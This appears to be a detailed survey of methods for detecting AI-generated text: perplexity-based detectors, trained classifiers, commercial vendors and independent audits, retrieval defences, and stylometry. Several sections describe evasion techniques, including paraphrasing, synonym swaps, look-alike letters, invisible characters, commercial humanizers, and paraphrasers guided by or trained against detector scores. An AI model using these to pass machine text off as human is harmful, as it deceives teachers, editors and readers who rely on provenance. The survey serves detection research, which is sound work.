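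Most of the surprise in both sentences comes from the word "otter". A chatbot asked for a sentence about an otter would be almost certain to use that word, but the detector does not have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem, after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text. Perplexity detectors can also mistake human text for machine text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that this happens with documents in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence, because the model predicts them so well.

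### Comparing a text with its alternatives

A better test is whether the wording is more predictable than other wordings of the same passage would have been. DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) published, makes the comparison by rewriting:

1. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word stretches of the passage until about 15% of the words are gone, and fills the gaps with its own words. It does this about 100 times.
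2. The scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. The detector subtracts the average for the rewrites from the figure for the original, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores. A large positive result counts as a sign of machine text.

The reasoning is that a model tends to pick wordings close to a peak in its own probabilities, so almost any change makes the text less probable. People choose words for other reasons, so a change to their text may raise or lower its probability. In the otter example, replacing "swam" with "slept" or "sang" lowers the log probability by an average of 1.24, while replacing "sang" with "swam" or "slept" raises it by an average of 1.45.

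On news articles from five models, DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the plain log probability. On short stories, DetectGPT raised AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.97. These tests gave DetectGPT a large advantage because they scored each text with the model that had written it. Outsiders could not get the probabilities needed to do this with ChatGPT.

DetectGPT is also slow. Changing one word changes the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each of the 100 rewrites from scratch. Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), leaves the text as it is and compares each token with the tokens the model would have drawn at that position. A single pass supplies all the probabilities this needs. The score is

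d = (ln p(text) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log probability that the model's own choices would have had on average, and σ is their standard deviation. In the example, ln p is −4.53 and μ is −5.14, both straight from the table's last row, and d is about 0.7. For "The otter sang." it is about −1.4. The otter adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. In the researchers' tests human passages scored close to 0 and machine passages around 3. A job that took DetectGPT 22 hours took four minutes. When the texts came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and other models had to stand in for scoring, the AUROC was 0.93 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.72 for DetectGPT.

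Binoculars divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The denominator is the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are, on average, to a second, closely related model. Hans and colleagues used two versions of Falcon-7B, an open-weight model. If the miniature model filled both roles, "The otter swam." would score 4.53 / 5.14, or 0.88, and "The otter sang." would score 1.23. Scores below the published threshold of 0.901 count as machine text, so Binoculars would flag only the first sentence, though three tokens are too few for a real detector to judge. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold.

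Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at an FPR of 0.01%. Shill and Nandi, on other texts, measured 74% at an FPR of 1%. Part of the problem may be that the scoring models are small and public, while the texts come from newer and larger models whose probabilities are secret. The more the two models differ, the less informative the score is. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, therefore use the order in which surprising and predictable tokens appear instead of the overall level of surprise. Machine text tends to return to a very predictable token straight after a surprising one. Their detector sorts tokens into a few levels of surprise, counts how often each level follows each other level, and checks whether the counts are closer to those from a collection of human text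 or of machine text. It beat 13 earlier methods on three commercial models, even though its probabilities came from a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. But it needs a collection of machine text for comparison, and *AdaDetectGPT*, another recent successor, also learns from training data how to use the log probabilities, so these methods now differ little from trained classifiers.

### Learning from labelled examples

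To train a classifier, a developer collects texts labelled human (0) or machine (1) and adjusts a neural network until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. OpenAI built an early classifier on RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, using web pages as the human examples and GPT-2 output as the machine examples.

Such a classifier can fail badly on text unlike its training examples. Jabarian and Imas tested a RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2's output, on texts by four models from 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the genre and model, so for some combinations it did worse than guessing. With the threshold at 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human passages. OpenAI's successor to that detector, released in January 2023, was trained on the output of 34 models. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of machine text and wrongly flagged 9%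 of human text, a likelihood ratio of less than 3. OpenAI withdrew it that July.

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trained a detector against a paraphraser to make it harder to fool by paraphrasing. The researchers took 160,000 human web documents and had a language model continue the opening words of each. The paraphraser then rewrote the machine texts and was rewarded when the detector rated a rewrite as human. The detector trained on the human texts, the machine originals and the latest rewrites. The two trained in turn until neither improved. On unedited text, RADAR's AUROC was about the same as its rivals', but in Shill and Nandi's test it caught only 24% of unedited machine text at 1% FPR. The human texts that look most like machine writing determine a strict threshold, and training against a paraphraser doesn't specifically address them.

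### Training on the hard cases

Pangram's method is aimed at exactly those texts. Emi and Spero, who work for the company, found that simply adding more examples soon stopped helping. Most documents are easy to classify, so after about 40,000 examples per genre the network had little left to learn from a random one, and even with 100,000 per genre its accuracy stayed below 98%. They went looking for the difficult ones, which machine-learning researchers call hard negatives:

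1. They trained a first classifier on about 40,000 texts per genre.
2. They ran it over a pool of some 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, less 4 million that they set aside for testing, and collected the ones it wrongly flagged, up to 10,000 per genre.
3. For each of these they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same subject and of the same length. For a two-star review of a named restaurant, the mirror is another two-star review of that restaurant.
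4. They added the human texts and their mirrors to the training set, retrained, and repeated the process for as long as the classifier improved.

The mirrors matter as much as the human texts. If the developers had added only a batch of wrongly flagged restaurant reviews, the network could have learned to label all restaurant reviews as human-written. When each one is paired with a machine-written review of the same place, the network can't tell them apart by subject or length and has to rely on how they are written.

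Mining hard examples cut the false positive rate on held-out documents from 2.29% to 0.02%, but those documents came from the same collections as the training texts. When Emi and Spero excluded all email from training, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron, forty times the average for familiar genres. After they trained it on other Enron emails, it made no errors on a test set of 1,000. Mining hard examples lowers false positives on the kinds of writing a detector company has collected, so a buyer with unusual texts should test some of them first.

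### What the vendors keep to themselves

In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the detector as a trained network that classifies documents as human, AI or mixed and also scores each sentence. The original version used perplexity and "burstiness", the variation of perplexity over a text, and Epoch AI still describes GPTZero that way. In the paper, the company withholds the architecture, the training settings and the proportion of paraphrased text in the training data.

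If a detector's training set is undisclosed, auditors cannot rule out that it included their test texts. Half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages are excerpts from old novels in Project Gutenberg, and others come from public collections of Amazon and Yelp reviews. Pangram's 2024 training pool held 15 million reviews and 7 million books. GPTZero acknowledges training on data from the genres Jabarian and Imas used, but says it did not explicitly train on their set. Vendors may also update a detector without notice, so the version in use can differ from the one audited.

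Text that people and models wrote together is also hard to label. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* that a strict 0 or 1 is inexact for such text. A vendor has to decide how to count it in training, and that decision affects the results customers get. In tests on college application essays, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when only the verdict "AI" counts as a flag. When "mixed" counted too, Pangram's rate was much higher, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold once low-confidence verdicts were also included. A school that treats "mixed" as an accusation therefore gets less accurate results than the vendor advertises.

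### Results on text that nobody has edited

In 2024 Liam Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a benchmark of more than six million texts from 11 models. They found that unfamiliar models, or just a change in how a model sampled its words, could mislead many detectors of the time. Commercial detectors have since improved much. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 of RAID's human texts and 200 new texts written by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly, though they may have encountered the human texts before because RAID is public.

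The most detailed independent audit is Jabarian and Imas's, from September 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Each of four models then wrote a counterpart to every passage, matched in subject and length. These are the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag:

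| Detector | FPR | GPT-4.1 texts caught | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 83.9% | 62.7% | 81.2% | 97.3% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Originality.ai's misses come from the threshold. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every genre and model, so it almost always scored machine text above human text, but many of Claude Opus 4's texts scored below 0.5. When the researchers used Youden's method to choose the best threshold for each genre, the detector missed 5% or less. Those thresholds ranged from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés, and the researchers chose them using the same texts on which they measured the misses. An ordinary customer checking one essay can't choose a threshold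 this way.

Short texts were harder to classify. Even with the best thresholds, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and Pangram flagged 0.5%. For Amazon reviews of fewer than 50 words, the rates rose to 3.0% for GPTZero and 1.9% for Pangram. Originality.ai did not score some passages that short. For a one-paragraph exam answer, these figures are a better guide than the ones in the table.

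GPTZero disputes its result, saying the researchers read the wrong field of its output, an average over sentences instead of the verdict on the document. The company's own run on the same texts gave one false flag instead of 14 and a detection rate of 99.3%, against 98.9% for Pangram. The objection is reasonable, because customers see the document verdict. But the company also used a version from December 2025, newer than the one in the audit, so its figures don't show how much of the improvement came from reading the right field.

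Audits from 2026 rank the detectors in a similar order. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares the accuracy of seven detectors at a fixed threshold, where 1 is perfect. Pangram scored 0.98, GPTZero scored 0.91, and Originality.ai and the open-source ImBD both scored 0.90. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored lower. Originality.ai caught more machine text than its overall accuracy suggests, but it also flagged more human text.

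In Epoch AI's tests of the June 2026 versions of three detectors, 16 of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai flagged were fiction. Its false positive rate was 10% for short stories and 1% for blogs and scientific writing. When a model read five passages by a scientist before imitating their style, each detector missed about a quarter or more of the results, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. Nobody had edited these texts, so prompting alone can be enough to evade detection.

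### Vendors' claims beside the independent results

Vendors advertise near-perfect figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects several, including Pangram's 99.98% accuracy on machine text and GPTZero's 99.76% average accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.08%. Turnitin puts its false positive rate at 0.51% for academic writing, according to Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review, in *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, that a buyer cannot check a 99% claim without running a benchmark.

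| Detector | Vendor's own FPR | Jabarian and Imas, 1,992 passages | Epoch AI, 495 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.004% | 0.00% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.08% | 0.71%, disputed | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0.51% | not tested | not tested |

The independent results are consistent with Pangram's claim, but the samples are far too small to confirm it. An FPR of 0.004% means one false flag per 25,000 human essays, and it would take about 75,000 human essays without a single flag to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports the largest test of Pangram's false positives with a published count. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, so the true rate for such abstracts could be as high as 0.11%. It also missed between 26% and 45% of abstracts that a model had rewritten,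 depending on the field. None of these three collections contains classroom essays, where the use of detectors is most disputed.

Vendors' comparisons with each other deserve less trust than their claims about themselves, since Pangram and GPTZero each came first in their own benchmark. In Pangram's, a 2024 test by Emi and Spero on 1,976 documents, Pangram was 99% accurate, while GPTZero missed 10% of machine text and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In GPTZero's, a 2026 test by Adam and colleagues on texts from GPT-5.2 and three other models of its generation, GPTZero caught more than 97% of machine text in every genre at an FPR below 1%, while Pangram and Originality.ai caught less than 90% in some genres. Both companies do at least share data for checking. Pangram released its 2024 test documents, and Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, offer researchers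 the raw predictions behind GPTZero's quarterly figures.

Specialised detectors may not stay ahead for long. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) asked general-purpose language models to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each text. The best closed models matched the trained detectors, with false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 human documents, but open-weight models were well behind. OpenAI's Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, while Pangram 4.1 cost $376 at its standard price.

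## What paraphrasing and small edits do to detector scores

The audits of commercial detectors used text straight from the model. In March 2023, Krishna, Song and colleagues measured how rewriting the text with another model affects detection, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, and trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. From these pairs, it learned to reword a passage while keeping its meaning. Users can set how many words it replaces and how much it reorders the content.

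For the test, GPT-2 XL continued passages from Wikipedia, DIPPER rewrote the results, and the researchers set every detector's threshold for a 1% FPR.

| Text | DetectGPT | GPTZero | OpenAI's classifier | Green-list watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.3% | 13.9% | 21.6% | 100% |
| DIPPER, about a fifth of the words changed | 28.7% | 9.1% | 19.2% | 97.1% |
| DIPPER, strongest setting | 4.6% | 1.2% | 14.8% | 57.2% |

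On an automatic similarity score, 94% of the most heavily rewritten texts were closer to their originals than two human translations of the same paragraph are to each other on average. After this result, paraphrasing became the standard stress test for detectors, but the early detectors were already weak. DetectGPT caught 1% or less of GPT-3.5 text before any paraphrasing.

### Searching the provider's records

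Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which a chatbot's provider stores every answer its model produces. When a teacher submits an essay, a program compares it with all the stored answers and flags it if the closest match is close enough, regardless of how predictable the wording is. The comparison can use embeddings, but BM25 worked better. BM25 is an old search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, and a paraphrase often keeps rare words such as names and technical terms.

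With 15 million stored passages and a 1% false positive rate, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages modelled on Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of those modelled on Wikipedia. It worked best on passages of at least 50 tokens and found fewer than a quarter of those with only 20.

Storage is the smallest problem. At ChatGPT's 2023 traffic of about two billion visits a month, the researchers estimated that the answers would fill 5 terabytes a month, roughly one portable hard disk. Accuracy is harder to maintain, because each stored answer is another text that a human-written essay might happen to resemble, so the threshold has to rise as the records grow. When the researchers increased the records from one million passages to 15 million, the detection rate on the Wikipedia material fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. Fifteen million passages are less than 1% of a month's answers at the 2023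 traffic. The researchers expect long texts to remain distinguishable among billions of answers, but probably only a provider has the records to check this.

Searching a provider's stored chatbot answers also puts users' privacy at risk, because anyone with access can find out whether a given text came up in somebody's private conversation. Krishna and colleagues would therefore give access only to trusted users, such as teachers investigating cheating. The search would also wrongly flag a human text that a model had recited, such as the Gettysburg Address, unless the provider checked its training data as well. It would flag an essay whose author asked a chatbot only to correct the commas, because the corrected essay is a stored answer. The records cover only one provider's models, and nobody stores what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers.

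### The same edits on human and machine text

Most later tests edited only the machine texts and compared them with untouched human ones, although people edit their own writing in many of the same ways. So in October 2026 Shill and Nandi applied every edit to both. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts in eight kinds of writing from RAID, produced eleven edited versions of each, and scored them with nine detectors. They kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on unedited human text.

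The table shows four of the detectors and seven of the edits. Each cell gives the share of machine texts flagged, followed by the share of human texts flagged. "Plain perplexity" uses only the average log probability of the tokens, and the RoBERTa classifier was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

| Edit | Binoculars | Plain perplexity | RADAR | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 1% | 21% / 1% | 24% / 1% | 23% / 1% |
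| One pass of DIPPER | 68% / 14% | 6% / 0% | 21% / 3% | 19% / 7% |
| Synonym swaps | 30% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 16% / 1% | 17% / 1% |
| Look-alike letters | 16% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Invisible characters | 80% / 62% | 95% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Extra spaces | 62% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 13% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Missing articles | 67% / 0% | 17% / 1% | 19% / 1% | 16% / 0% |
| Misspellings | 72% / 0% | 19% / 1% | 22% / 1% | 21% / 1% |

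One pass of DIPPER lowers Binoculars' detection rate by only six points, but the false flags it causes reduce the detector's reliability more. When both human and machine text have gone through DIPPER, the likelihood ratio of a Binoculars flag falls from 74 to about 5. If all 1,000 students in the earlier class had run their essays through DIPPER, Binoculars would flag 68 of the 100 machine-written essays and 126 of the 900 student-written ones.

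After synonym swaps, Binoculars catches only 30% of the machine texts, but it flags almost no human ones, so a flag is still strong evidence that a text is machine-written. The swaps kept the meaning better than the paraphrasing model DIPPER did, with a sentence similarity to the originals of 0.92 compared with 0.87.

Tests that edit only the machine text can make a detector look better than it is. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 when only the machine texts were paraphrased with DIPPER, because the paraphraser leaves its own regularities in whatever it rewrites. When the human texts were paraphrased too, the AUROC was 0.81. Shill and Nandi repeated the study on DetectRL, a second public benchmark, for 162 combinations of detector and edit in all. Editing only the machine texts raised AUROC in 39 combinations, and 31 of those rises were statistically significant. Editing both the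 human and machine texts produced no significant rise in any combination.

Detection rates also depend on the collection of texts. On DetectRL, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 78%, while machine translation into another language and back lowered it to 9%. RADAR still detected 43% of the back-translated machine texts, about as many as before translation, but it also flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts as machine-written.

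### Why the two kinds of detector fail on different edits

Perplexity-based detectors lose most of their signal on machine text after synonym swaps, because the swaps make the text less predictable. On Binoculars, the swaps moved the average machine text's score 74% of the way towards the average human score. Scores for human texts moved in the same direction by only 30% of that distance.

Trained classifiers such as RADAR respond to vocabulary and style across the whole text, and changing every fifth word leaves most of both intact. RADAR's AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

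Classifiers fail instead on edits that readers are unlikely to notice. A Cyrillic letter inside a word splits it into fragments that were rare in the classifier's training data. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in all three language models they tried as classifiers, so the weakness is not limited to RoBERTa. Adding paragraph breaks alone also cut the RoBERTa classifier's detection rate from 23% to 1%.

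Invisible characters make some perplexity-based detectors flag nearly everything, probably because the characters repeat. Once a model has processed the same hidden character dozens of times, it predicts the next one easily, and the whole text then looks very predictable regardless of its author. The effect depends on the scoring model. On human texts with hidden characters inserted, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% with GPT-Neo and 99.9% with the pair of Falcon models that its developers recommend, although the Falcon version is the better detector on ordinary text. The inserted characters were so dense that almost no run of three letters survived intact. A few stray ones from a word processor should have much less effect.

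### Cleaning the text before scoring it

Character edits leave the words in place, so a program can reverse them. Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters, replaced 47 look-alike characters with the Latin letters they imitate, and reduced every run of spaces to a single space. After this cleaning, 97% of the texts with invisible characters were identical to their originals, and the plain perplexity detector's false-flag rate fell from 98% to 1%. Cleaning restored detection rates fully for texts with invisible characters, to 86–104% of normal for those with look-alike letters, and to 90–100% for those with extra spaces.

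Cleaning the texts with a longer list of look-alike characters made four of the nine detectors flag more unedited human writing. The list comes from Unicode, the standard that assigns every character its code, and contains 1,861 look-alikes of ordinary letters and digits. It altered 15% of the unedited texts, compared with 3% for the short table, partly because it turns some look-alikes of a capital I into a small l.

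*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a similar repair for another RoBERTa detector. Texts with look-alike letters evaded it in 41% of cases, but in 2% after a program mapped the letters back to the originals. The detector was still unusable because it flagged 76.3% of formal human texts at its default threshold.

Mady and colleagues found that developers should clean the text they score but not the text they train on. RAID contains edited copies of each text, and cleaning turns many of them into exact duplicates, which the developer's software then discards. This removed 35% of the texts in their RAID sample, including every example of look-alike letters and invisible characters. A classifier trained on cleaned text and run on uncleaned text caught 11% of machine texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters. A classifier trained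 on raw text and run on cleaned text caught 97% of each.

No cleaning program can reverse a synonym swap or a paraphrase, because nothing in the new text records the old wording.

### Short texts and unfamiliar models

Shill and Nandi also cut some of the texts to 50, 100 and 200 words. At 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT caught 32% of the machine texts, down from 72%, and its false positive rate stayed at 1%. RADAR caught 74%, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts, so its flags were almost no evidence that a text was machine-written. Binoculars was stable at every length. A teacher checking one-paragraph answers could therefore miss machine text with Fast-DetectGPT or falsely accuse students with RADAR.

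For eight of the nine detectors, the model that wrote a text affected scores more than any edit did. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. On text from MPT, an older open model without chat training, it scored 0.430, which is worse than guessing. The 0.57 gap is three times the loss from synonym swaps, the edit that hurt Binoculars most. The best results all came from text in which the model always chose its most likely next token, and the worst from text in which it drew tokens at random. Two studies of the same edit can therefore disagree because they used different models or settings.

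### Rewriting aimed at detectors

DIPPER was trained without detectors, and a chatbot that rewrites a paragraph on request does not optimize against them either. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small language model rewrite ChatGPT's answers in two rounds, and the lighter rewriting made them easier to detect. After both rounds, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857 on one of the two collections, but many scores had drifted towards the threshold of 0.5.

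Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) tested 11 detectors in *PADBen* on text that models had paraphrased up to three times. The detectors performed better on paraphrased machine text than on human text that a model had paraphrased. Perrone and Romano found the same weakness on rewritten human text. Binoculars' AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.59 across the benchmark's tasks, and Fast-DetectGPT's best was 0.79. The tasks use single sentences and pairs of sentences, and such short texts probably account for part of these low scores.

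Commercial humanizers are designed to evade detectors. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various Machine-Generated Text Detection Methods*, ran 201 machine texts through one called GPTinf. They report F1, a score up to 1 that falls both when a detector misses machine text and when it flags human text. Binoculars fell from 0.75 to 0.55, a RoBERTa classifier from 0.76 to 0.66, and a set of five simple style measures, such as word length and punctuation, from 0.72 to 0.67. A combination of all three had the highest score beforehand, 0.81, and fell to 0.67. Shportko and Verbitsky write that RoBERTa showed almost no degradation, but its F1 fell by 0.10 in their results. They tested only one tool on a small number of texts.

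A larger comparison shows that commercial humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses a public leaderboard on which 11 commercial tools rewrite the same 33 machine texts and seven commercial detectors score the results. On average, the detectors gave the weakest tool's output a 0.13 probability of being human and the strongest tool's output a 0.96 probability.

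The rewriting also damaged the content. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the 20 texts that contained any. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases rather than speech. The tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the texts. The program that checked for these changes made some errors. The tools that evaded detection best did not reliably lose more facts.

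Wang and colleagues also had language models rewrite 92 passages by US federal agencies in stereotyped chatbot prose, then ran the results through an open-weight humanizer. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and a RoBERTa detector separated the humanized versions from the human originals with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69, and caught between 5% and 20% of the humanized versions at a 5% FPR. Humanizing made the texts easier to detect for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROCs on the chatbot versions had been only 0.54 and 0.57. On the versions that 2026 models wrote, both were below 0.4, so these detectors tended to rate the machine rewrites as more human than the originals. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, reached an AUROC of 0.86 when asked who had produced each text, but at its natural threshold of 0.5 it called 24% of the human originals machine-made.

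Researchers have also built paraphrasers that use detector scores directly. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite machine text using an open detector's scores as a guide, and compared the result with an ordinary paraphrase by the same model. Detection rates are given at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). The MAGE classifier is named after the dataset its developers trained it on.

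| Detector | Unedited | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32% | 33% | 0.3% |
| RADAR | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| MAGE classifier | 77% | 62% | 14% |
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 30% | 13% |

Paraphrasing guided by a detector cut the detection rate by an average of 88% across eight detectors, compared with 30% for ordinary paraphrasing. GPT-4o rated the quality of most guided paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5. Guidance from one detector also worked against the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors learn similar patterns of human writing. If so, a text that passes one detector will tend to pass others, and passing a second adds little evidence that a person wrote it.

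*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a small paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low scores from two detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, four detectors caught an average of 2.4% of its output. The two detectors not used in training, Binoculars and the MAGE classifier, caught 0.2% and 8.9%. The test ran Binoculars on small GPT-2 models instead of the usual Falcon pair, which probably made it easier to evade. The study did not test any commercial detectors, so its results cannot be carried over to Pangram or GPTZero.

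### Detectors trained on edited text

Training detectors on edited text can protect them against some paraphrasing but not all. RADAR was trained against a paraphraser. In Cheng and colleagues' test, ordinary paraphrasing did not lower its detection rate, but guided paraphrasing cut it by two thirds.

Mady and colleagues trained their detector on 1.5 million texts, including RAID's edited versions. On RAID's official test, whose labels the organisers keep secret, it caught 96.6% of machine texts at a 1% FPR, edited and unedited combined. Paraphrased texts were harder to catch, with detection rates of 76% to 90% across eight versions of the system. Extra training on paraphrases brought no improvement, though the researchers had expected it to help and named the detector after that method. When they trained one version three times, changing only the random starting point, its detection rate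 at a 1% FPR varied by almost 11 points.

Training a detector on one benchmark's edited texts can also make it worse elsewhere. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, treat the probabilities of successive tokens as a signal and look for rhythms in it. They trained one version on RAID's plain texts and another on the full collection, which adds edited texts and more varied sampling.

| Test texts | AUROC, plain training | AUROC, full training |
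|---|---|---|
| RAID, edited and unedited | 0.836 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.877 | 0.818 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.784 | 0.739 |

The full training greatly improved results on RAID but worsened them on every family of models that RAID does not contain. When Mady and colleagues used about six times as many RAID texts, the detection rate similarly rose by half a point on RAID but fell by more than three points on texts from MAGE. They also tested other teams' detectors from RAID's public ranking. One, ADAL, caught 96% of RAID's machine texts at a 5% FPR but averaged only 55% accuracy on three other collections, where guessing would score 50%. A detector may rank high for robustness only because it has learned that benchmark.

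Mady and colleagues' detector was trained only on English. Its human examples date from before 2022, most of its machine examples come from models of 2023 or earlier, and its developers did not test it on humanizers. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) compared detectors in seven Central European languages, including Czech, Hungarian and Polish, after paraphrasing and after letters were swapped for look-alikes. The detectors they fine-tuned on languages of the region were the most robust to these changes, ahead of ready-made classifiers and perplexity-based methods. Their paraphraser was an ordinary language model that had not been trained to evade detectors.

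## Stylometry and its use on machine text

Stylometry measures writing habits that an analyst can name and count. Trained detectors also respond to vocabulary and style, but it is hard to tell which habits a neural network has learned to detect. Some researchers use stylometry to look for the style of language models in general, or of one model. Others compare a disputed text with the supposed author's earlier writing, which comes closer to what a teacher or an editor wants to know.

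### What stylometry counts

The earliest measures were simple averages. In 1851 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed word length as a test of authorship, and later scholars tried sentence length and vocabulary size. Word length failed, as Juola explains in *Authorship Attribution* (2006), because one author's average changes from text to text and different authors can have the same average. Sentence length also proved unstable.

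Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", identify a writer better than content words do. Writers need them whatever the topic and mostly choose them without noticing. Content words depend on the subject, so any two retellings of Little Red Riding Hood will contain "wolf" and "basket", whoever wrote them. The best-known success with function words is the attribution of the Federalist Papers, 85 essays from 1787 and 1788 arguing for the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed 12 of them. In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of 30 function words to assign the 12 to Madison, and nearly all historians agree.

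Analysts also count character sequences, such as every run of three characters, which capture word endings, short words and punctuation together. *Stylometry and forensic science*, a 2024 literature review by Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues, reports that runs of two and three characters did best in a 2007 comparison of 39 kinds of marker. Other programs label each word's part of speech and count the patterns, though the labelling introduces errors. Punctuation is a good marker only if no editor has changed it. Researchers have proposed more than a thousand markers without agreeing on the best, and they usually test them on long texts of similar genre and topic. Such tests overstate how well the methods will work on the short, mixed texts of a real case.

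### A small comparison with Burrows's Delta

John Burrows's Delta, published in 2002, is the standard way to turn word counts into a comparison. The analyst takes the most common words in a collection of texts and finds each word's average frequency and standard deviation. Each text then gets a z-score for each word, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

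Δ = (1/n) Σ |z(disputed text) − z(candidate)|

Here n is the number of words compared, and a smaller Delta means a closer match. In this invented example, either Ana or Ben wrote a disputed essay. The figures are uses per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed essay | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 52 (−1.0) | 56 (−0.5) | 68 (+1.0) |
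| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 27 (−0.6) | 29 (−0.2) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 (+1.5) | 7 (+1.0) | 4 (−0.5) |

For Ana the differences are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so Delta is 0.47. For Ben they are 2.0, 0.8 and 2.0, so Delta is 1.6, and the essay is much closer to Ana's writing. Using z-scores keeps very common words from outweighing the others. The essay and Ben's writing differ by 16 uses of "the" and only 4 of "but", but both gaps are two standard deviations, so they count equally. A real analysis would compare the frequencies of a hundred words or more.

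### Choosing among candidates and verifying one author

Delta ranks only the candidates the analyst supplies, so it would still rank Ana first if a chatbot had written the essay. The method suits cases like the Federalist Papers, where historians knew the author was one of two men and had plenty of undisputed essays by both, from the same years and on the same topic. Another example is the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally published under L. Frank Baum's name. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small language model on each author's works. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by others, and the method confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the disputed book.

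Attribution is riskier when the true author may not be among the candidates. In the 1990s, the scholar Don Foster used a battery of stylometric tests to attribute an obscure poem, "A Funeral Elegy", to Shakespeare, and the finding reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Other scholars showed that John Ford was a much more likely author, and by 2002 Foster agreed.

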